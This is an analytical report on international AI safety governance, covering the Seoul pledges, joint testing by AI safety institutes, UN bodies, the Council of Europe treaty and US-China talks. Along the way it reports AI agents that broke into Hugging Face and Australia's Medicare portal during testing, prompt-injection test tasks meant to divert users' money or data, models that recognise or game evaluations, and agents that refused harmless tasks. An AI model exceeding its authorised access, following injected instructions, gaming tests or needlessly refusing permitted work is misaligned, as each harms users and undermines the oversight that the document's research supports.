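- define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
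- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- neither develop nor deploy a model at all if it could not keep them there;
- publish a safety framework describing all this by the summit in France.

The fourth promise covers development as well as release, so it would apply to unreleased models such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack. It makes no exception for companies whose rivals are less careful.

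The text is much less strict elsewhere. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do more harm than good. The signatories said that their approach to all these points might change as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly. Nobody is responsible for checking that companies comply, and the text sets no penalty if they don't.

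Four more companies joined later. The next table sorts all twenty by headquarters, using the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Inflection AI; IBM had only summarised existing practices |
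| China | 3 | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
| South Korea | 2 | Naver | Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | Cohere | None |
| Europe | 1 | None | Mistral |

Nine of the eleven American signatories had kept the promise to publish, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. These figures allow a better comparison of regions than the AI Safety Index grades, because every company had promised the same thing by the same date. However, they measure only whether a document exists, and most signatories outside the United States come from countries with only one or two signatories.

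Mistral, Z.ai and xAI all signed the Seoul commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). xAI had only a draft framework when METR compiled an earlier version of its list, but has since published one. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published one by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute. Even if Mistral has sent the European Commission a framework in confidence, it would not have kept its promise to publish one. DeepSeek, which also failed the Index, never signed the Seoul commitments, so it did not break them.

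The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, took a stricter view. In a February 2025 press release, carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), it said that most of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to live up to every component of the pledge. It therefore grouped Meta, which had published a framework with gaps, with Mistral, which had published no framework.

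### Did the pledge change what companies did?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge didn't cause those. It may have contributed to the other nine. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline approached, and it's hard to think of another reason for the timing.

Getting a company to write a framework is easier than getting it to act on one. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Frameworks are supposed to produce such decisions, but the best-known examples came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would probably have had frameworks anyway.

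The promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control has held up worst. All four companies that have since weakened their own pledges to pause had signed it. Whether this breaks the Seoul text is debatable, since one clause lets a company's approach change. A rival deciding whether to slow down gets little reassurance from a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome.

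The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but many frameworks are worded too vaguely for anyone to do so.

The pledge's most lasting effect may have come through legislation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that new laws increasingly include these frameworks in their reporting requirements. California legislators would have found it harder to require companies to publish frameworks if no company had already written one.

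Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the pledge at Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024 use similar language, and hoped that other Chinese companies would sign the Seoul pledge in time for the Paris summit. 01.AI and MiniMax did join, but neither had published a framework by the end of 2025.

### The institutes' network

AI safety institutes can check a developer's claims if they agree on how to test. Ten of them have formed a network for this purpose since 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

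In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that the British statement presents this as a renewed focus on testing methods. The change fits the summits' shift away from safety, but the network's work has remained similar. A month after the renaming, it published a study of whether AI agents commit fraud.

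That study was its third joint exercise. The second tested how well chatbots keep to safety rules in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. It was needed because companies train and test their safeguards mostly in English, which may leave gaps in other languages, as GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* explains. The third tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a part on cyberattacks.

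*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leakage tests in detail. The institutes collected 156 tasks in English, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others paired a harmless request with a prompt injection meant to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests that were vague or risky to carry out, such as posting a set of tweets when one contains a password.

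A large closed model (Model A) and a smaller open-weight model (Model B) carried out the tasks with simulated tools, so that mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. Two other models then judged each run, and people fluent in the language judged it separately.

Human evaluators judged that Model A handled an average of 46% of tasks safely and Model B 23%. Model A's results ranged from 33% to 57% across languages, and Model B's from 14% to 35%. The best results in the earlier chatbot exercise reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but Seah and colleagues think the drop indicates that agents are harder to make safe.

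A low figure doesn't always mean the model was unsafe. A model also failed if it refused a harmless task outright or, on the vague tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, the agent was unable to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks.

The study also did not show that safeguards are reliably better in English. The two models together passed about 40% of tasks in English and roughly 35% overall. Each language's figure is based on only 312 results, so chance could move it by about five points in either direction. Each model also attempted each task only once. Seah and colleagues found that Model A was safer in English than in other languages, but Model B wasn't.

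### Testing across languages and laboratories

The institutes were more interested in their methods than in the scores, and they found many problems with those methods. Translating the tasks was fairly easy, but the agents' tools are code. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent failed for a reason unrelated to safety. Machine translation was not reliable enough to prevent this. One of the models also tended to switch out of the task's language, and it answered Telugu tasks in Telugu only about half the time.

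Using models as judges would save a lot of human work, but the two judges weren't good enough. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient. For example, they classified a task as harmless even though it required an agent to move money out of stolen accounts. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the human judges, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction in every language.

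People also disagreed. Institutes will give the same behaviour different marks if they differ on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators forced every run into a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark a run as impossible to judge.

Some agents also noticed that the test was a simulation. One applied for a social security number under an invented identity, and in the same answer warned people to use such simulations responsibly. A tester can't tell whether that agent would have refused in real life.

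This exercise had no visible effect on any developer. An effect was unlikely because Seah and colleagues don't name the models, so no customer or regulator can ask the companies to explain the results. The benefit is indirect. If institutes in Singapore, Paris and London test in the same way, a company or a foreign government will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as one country's bias. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model and making results comparable. The British institute says the members will focus on agents next.

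Australia's parliamentary committee hopes to rely on this network to check developers based abroad, a much larger job than the network does now. Most of those developers are in the United States, which is a member but isn't listed as a participant in either of the last two joint exercises. The United States did, however, test Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Britain.

China isn't a member. Members can still download and test its open-weight models, as CAISI has done, but they can't see how Chinese companies test those models before release or what unreleased models do. Chinese experts have built their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls pivotal for the country's governance of frontier AI. Tabassi and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese state research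 academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and benchmarks. The world could end up with two sets of test methods, in which case passing a test in China would be little evidence that a model would pass one in Britain.

### A shared account of the evidence

China takes part in the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley requested. Its second edition appeared on 3 February 2026. A team of more than 30 writers led by Yoshua Bengio drafts the text, and outside specialists comment on early versions. A consolidated draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel of government nominees. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers decide the final text and make no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to stay involved.

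The panel has nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States nominated no one, and Bengio confirmed that it declined to support this edition after supporting the first. The loss is more political than scientific, because researchers from American universities are among the writers and senior advisers. But the government with authority over most frontier developers has not endorsed the shared account of what their models can do.

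Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the top four companies in the AI Safety Index, all reviewed the draft. The bottom five, which had the most to learn from the exercise, are not on the list of company reviewers. The list doesn't show whether they declined or weren't asked.

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most efforts to manage risk remain voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. They also report that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it, much as the agents in the institutes' exercise did. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and short of quantitative benchmarks.

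No developer is known to have changed a practice because of the report. The report instead addresses what it calls the evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. A common text can stop negotiators from arguing about whether a risk exists, but they still have to agree on how much of it to accept.

### What Chinese and Western scientists agreed

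Some scientists have jointly recommended policy, which the report is not allowed to do. The best-known series of such meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Participants have included Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power in ways people haven't approved, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. In Venice that September, they called on states to prepare jointly for emergencies and to fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set verifiable red lines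 and asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them.

These statements are more specific than anything ministers have signed since Seoul, and they are evidence that Chinese and Western experts see similar dangers. The same people carry ideas between institutions. Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Zhang publicly welcomed the Seoul commitments. The dialogues may also have influenced the "red line" in the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, though the term was already common.

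The scientists speak only for themselves, however, and they could agree more easily because none of them had to halt a product. None of the three Chinese companies in the Index has published a framework containing such red lines. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they came at least close to crossing the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Neither the scientists who drew that line nor any government that had signed a summit declaration had agreed on what should happen next.

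## Treaties, United Nations bodies and international reporting

Governments could agree by treaty on what each must do when a developer's AI agents attack computers in another country. The first binding treaty on AI is not yet in force, and its drafters were mainly concerned with other harms. Most of the other formal mechanisms, at the United Nations and elsewhere, collect information or host discussions.

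### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature. The text, available from the Council of Europe (2024), aims to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party to it must, among other things:

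- protect human rights, privacy and democratic processes when AI affects them;
- give people a way to complain and seek a remedy if an AI system violates their rights;
- identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and where appropriate require tests before first use;
- assess whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium;
- have an independent body oversee compliance.

Of the Convention's duties, the duty to assess and reduce risks is the most relevant to frontier safety. A government could fulfil it by requiring developers to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, since a pandemic would violate people's rights on a huge scale. But a government might instead regulate only biased hiring software. The Convention sets no capability thresholds and doesn't mention weapons or loss of control.

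The duties also apply unevenly to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, governments must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but they can choose between applying the Convention's obligations and taking other measures (European Commission, 2025). Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl).

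*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal commentary from Opinio Juris, warns that this lack of clarity could jeopardise the treaty's overall aim. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, also expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect.

The Convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. According to Opinio Juris, the security exemption doesn't depend on who carries out the activity, so it could cover a developer's work for an intelligence agency.

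The Convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A lawyer could argue that the test in which OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal put patients' privacy at risk, even though it apparently exposed no patient records.

Parties must also exchange relevant information "as appropriate" about AI's significant effects on rights, including risks that arise in research. If Australia and the United States had both been parties in June 2026, Australia could have cited this duty when asking for information. But the duty falls on governments, and the US government can't pass on what a company hasn't told it.

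### Why the Convention isn't in force

A country that signs a treaty expresses support for it, but becomes a party only by ratifying it, which often requires a vote in parliament. According to Overheid.nl's list, twenty states and the EU had signed the Convention as of 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The European Parliament had backed ratification by 455 votes to 101, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast.

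The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. Once these conditions are met, there is a three-month wait, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. As of 26 November, the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) listed no action on the Convention that month. Even if the four remaining ratifications all arrived in December, the Convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

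The United States and Britain signed on the first day but haven't ratified. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, points out that signatories are expected not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose even before they ratify it. Signing therefore has some effect, but it wouldn't oblige either government to make a developer test a model.

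Portfolio draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the Convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments show what they support. Ratifying would constrain them more, because once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties would interpret it and could gradually narrow each country's freedom to write its own rules. Portfolio suggests governments may be especially wary of this if their competitors aren't taking on similar duties at the same pace. Developers give much the same reason for not pausing alone.

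That caution seems excessive given how little the Conference could do. It can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes, but it can't fine or sanction anyone. Each party must report on its own compliance within two years of joining and periodically after that. A party can withdraw with about three months' notice.

China can't currently join the Convention. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and countries that helped draft it may sign, and Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* doesn't list China among the drafters. Once the Convention is in force, the Council of Europe could invite other countries, but only if every party agrees.

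The Convention may eventually matter more as a base for later agreements. Its preamble allows governments to add further instruments on specific issues, so they could write a protocol on frontier AI without starting again. They would still have to negotiate its contents, and the Convention does not require any country to do so.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make rules.

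The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. Their mandate excludes military uses. They are to produce an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning they can describe a danger but can't tell governments which law to pass.

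This is close to the purpose of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose leader, Yoshua Bengio, is also a member of the Panel. The Panel's subject is broader, since it also covers AI's opportunities and its economic and social effects. It also has a clearer mandate from the world's governments, because the Assembly voted on its members. AP reported that the February 2026 vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

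American experts can still take part, and the Panel's 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese. But the Panel can't demand documents from a company or enter a laboratory. Like the AI Safety Index, it depends on what developers choose to disclose about unreleased models.

The Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss safety, human rights, access to AI and how national rules fit together. The first was in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is planned for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarize the discussion, but governments don't negotiate a binding text. Governments' first priority is capacity building, which leaves less time to discuss safety.

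Even so, the Dialogue gives countries without AI developers a regular chance to question countries that have them. Kenya or Uruguay can raise a failure there without belonging to the G7 or having an AI safety institute, although nobody has to answer.

### The Security Council

The Security Council has the strongest powers in the UN and can impose obligations on every member state. It did so for a comparable danger in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. In principle, the Council could demand similar laws for frontier AI, including in countries that have signed no treaty on it.

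Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council at a briefing on 23 September 2026 that AI could be a risk to all, AP reported. A briefing creates no obligations. To create them, the Council would need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, can therefore each block a rule they don't want to follow.

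### Reports from companies to the OECD

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima Process. Under the code, developers should look for risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, started a system for companies to report how they follow the code.

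A company fills in a questionnaire with seven parts:

1. how it identifies and evaluates risks;
2. how it manages them and secures its systems;
3. what it publishes about its models;
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents;
5. how it marks AI-generated content;
6. what safety research it funds;
7. how it contributes to wider human interests.

The OECD then publishes the answers. Every company responds to the same questions, so their answers are easier to compare than their safety frameworks, which each company organises in its own way. But filing is voluntary, and the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true.

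Twenty organisations filed in the first round, in 2025. Three of them, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have the three best grades among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. Many of the others were businesses that use or adapt AI, including several Japanese telecoms companies. Among frontier developers, the voluntary scheme seems to have attracted mainly those that already disclosed the most.

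The OECD's review of the filings found that companies were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, often by having people try to make a model misbehave. Large technology companies tended to have more developed practices than smaller organisations, and tools for showing where AI-generated content came from were still at an early stage outside the largest firms. These findings help identify common practices, but they can't show how frontier developers in general behave, because the sample didn't include six of the nine graded companies.

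### A common format for incidents

The Hiroshima questionnaire asks how a company handles incidents in general. To warn others about a particular incident, authorities in different countries need to record the same facts in the same way. The OECD proposed a common format for reporting incidents in February 2025. It has 29 items, including what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved, but only seven are compulsory.

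The OECD also distinguishes between an incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, and a hazard, in which it could plausibly have done so. Harm includes injury, violations of rights and disruption of critical infrastructure. The Medicare breach could be either, depending on whether unauthorised access counts as harm when nobody's records were exposed. A reporting system that left out hazards might miss the events that could warn other countries in time.

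A reporting format doesn't oblige anyone to use it, and it doesn't settle who must report, how quickly, or to which country. Those last three gaps left Australia waiting for an email. The EU may close some of them within its own borders, under a proposal that isn't law yet. According to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a digest by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, EU governments agreed in October on a negotiating position that would give each country one entry point for cybersecurity and data incident reports, with measures to coordinate notices across borders.

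American agencies have more directly addressed the kind of event that happened in Australia. On 16 October they published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent, during training or evaluation, takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The practices include reporting, but they are national guidance. If other countries write their own versions, a developer whose agent has entered systems in five countries may have to prepare five different reports, and some governments may receive none.

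### China's new organisation

Chinese officials proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its purposes are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

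According to Arab 48, the founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia are among the Asian members. The United States isn't a member. Of the three countries with a failing company in the Index, only China is a member.

Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the founding agreement a treaty. A treaty can create an organisation without setting rules for how AI is built, so the label alone doesn't make the agreement a counterpart to the European convention. The aims that Xinhua lists don't include a testing requirement, a threshold or a power to inspect. Arab 48 describes the signing as the first official step towards launching WAICO, so in July the organisation was still closer to a plan than to a working regulator.

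WAICO might eventually run training, agree on technical standards or give members a shared way to evaluate models. If it persuaded Chinese developers to publish safety frameworks, it would succeed where the Seoul pledge and the European convention have not. So far, its membership suggests that many countries want a larger part in AI, but it is weaker evidence that they agree on frontier safety.

### The dispute over global rules

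President Trump most recently gave the American case at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said that "superintelligence" has harmful elements that need careful management, so he acknowledged the risk but objected to who would manage it.

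American officials had already made this argument at the UN. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. AP reported that during the vote on the Panel, the American representative called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. She said her government would not hand authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

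The worry about authoritarian influence has some basis. China already tests chatbots for political content, and if such governments helped write a worldwide standard for "safe" AI, it could become a cover for censorship. But this worry is about what the rules should say and who should write them. It is a much weaker objection to a common form for reporting break-ins, which wouldn't control anyone's speech or slow any model down.

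The United States also makes decisions with global effects. Its order in June cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, and Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reports that this caused worry in Europe about depending on American technology. Without international rules, other governments may have to live with rules set by the United States.

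China argues for shared rules with the UN at the centre. The day after the WAICO signing, President Xi Jinping said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He called for AI to stay under human control and offered developing countries 5,000 training places. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above others'.

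That last point suits China, because the United States cites national security when it restricts chip exports. Rules that made such restrictions harder to justify would help Chinese developers catch up. Xi's call for human control may still be sincere, but China could support it by addressing frontier risk in its binding domestic rules, which still hardly mention it. China also says that the UN should have the central role, yet it has put its new organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai, outside the UN system. *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a more favourable account carried by Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023.

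The EU comes closest to supporting binding rules in practice, because it has its own AI law and is the only party to have ratified the Convention. Its rules do not cover laboratories abroad, so it has reason to want agreements with other governments, but its leaders also want to rely less on those governments. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the agenda for their summit in Dublin on 13 November covered competitiveness and "AI sovereignty" as well as international cooperation on governance. Europe could defend strict international rules while trying to build up Mistral, the company with the lowest grade in the Index.

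Countries that use frontier AI but build none have the simplest case for a say in how it is governed. An AI agent or an attacker may harm their people, and a foreign government may switch off a model their hospitals and businesses depend on. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI can't be left to a handful of countries or companies and that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

It is harder to know how these countries would use a vote on AI rules. A country that fears being cut off may want open-weight models to stay freely available, while one worried about misuse may want strict limits on their release, and some countries want both. A UN majority might therefore vote for wider access before stricter safety, and developers in the United States and China could ignore the result unless their own governments enforced it.

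I think the American objection is strongest against a world regulator with authority over what companies may build, and weak against shared evidence and incident reports. None of these bodies is such a regulator. The problem for supporters of global rules is that the mechanisms that include both the United States and China impose no binding duties on frontier AI, and neither country is a party to the one treaty with binding duties.

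| Mechanism | Members | United States | China | Binding? | Frontier risks? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Signed, not ratified | No | Yes for parties, once in force | Only through general duties on risk | National oversight, reports and recommendations; no sanctions |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Two experts; government voted against the Panel | Two experts | No | Can assess them, except military uses | None |
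| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Entitled to take part | Entitled to take part | No | Can discuss them | None |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Yes, with a veto | Yes, with a veto | Its decisions can be; a briefing isn't | Briefed on them; no binding rules | Sanctions possible |
| Hiroshima reporting | Organisations that volunteer | In the G7; three graded companies filed in 2025 | Not in the G7; no graded company filed in 2025 | No | Yes | Publication of answers |
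| OECD incident format | Any authority that adopts it | OECD member | Not an OECD member | No | Yes, if they cause an incident or hazard | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | No | Yes | Founding agreement sets up a body, not rules for developers | Only a general aim of safe AI | None announced |
| AI summits | Varies; 88 endorsements at New Delhi | Signed some declarations | Signed some declarations | No | Less over time | None |
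| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Yes | No | No | Yes, through test methods | None |

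## Talks between the United States and China, and how an agreement could be verified

No treaty or UN body yet obliges both the United States and China to do anything about frontier AI, so the most direct way to get a shared rule is a deal between the two governments. President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to open an incident channel, through which each government would warn the other of serious AI incidents. Neither government agreed to limit what its developers may build.

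### From Beijing to Washington

The week after the first meeting, held in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, China's foreign ministry said that the presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on it, SCMP (2026) reported. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the visit mainly as a package of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by the term.

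Commentators on each side think their own country is negotiating from strength. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attribute Washington's interest in AI talks to a fear of losing the race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both countries can't be ahead, but their shared confidence probably helps, because a government that believes it is behind has more reason to resist limits.

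By September the two countries' trade negotiators were also discussing AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the discussions candid, in-depth and constructive. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The table uses the American list as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

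| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | AI |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China SI Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Bilateral, for "SI incidents" | Bilateral, for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

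The US and Chinese passages on AI are nearly identical except for what they call the technology, so negotiators had presumably agreed the wording in advance. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence, Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The two names could cause trouble later, because an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an "SI incident" must involve an exceptionally capable system, while an "AI incident" might involve any chatbot.

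American officials also limit where the talks may lead. Stan reports that Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A warning line between the two capitals is compatible with that position, but a joint inspectorate with authority over American data centres would be much harder to reconcile with it.

### What followed Shenzhen

Before the third meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would have been useful because China's compulsory tests do not cover frontier risk and the American tests are voluntary.

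Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they also agreed to map out an action plan for "strategic stability", but that plan covers the whole relationship, not just AI.

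Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He had previously resisted regulation, so this was a change, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't explain what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) had used more definite wording the day before, but it is a brief item on a financial news site and weak evidence that the two governments have agreed on minimum standards.

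Trump also said, "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The new American chip rule came three days before the summit, which fits his reading.

Bessent gave the most specific account of what the presidents had agreed. He told CNBC on 20 November that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The broader version would prevent a drone from choosing a target by itself, while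 the narrower one would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement, so nobody outside the meeting can settle which version is right. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A partial precedent dates from November 2024, when the White House announced that President Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding covers far more weapons but is less well documented.

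The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi plans to attend, the Russian newspaper AiF reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade may take up much of their time, because the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. A G20 agreement on AI looks less likely than a bilateral one, because the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology.

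### What an incident channel needs

As of early December, neither government was known to have opened the incident channel. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements hadn't specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear which incidents would qualify.

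The definition of a reportable incident has to be narrow enough that officials aren't overwhelmed by reports of minor problems, such as rude chatbot replies, but it can't require proof of damage, or the warning will come too late. A workable list might include an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the other country's government systems or critical infrastructure, the theft of a frontier model's weights, and a developer losing control of an agent that is still running. An AI-driven market crash, which the investor Stephen Wu raised in written comments to AFP, is a harder case because the cause might be unclear for weeks and the government that reported it could make the panic worse.

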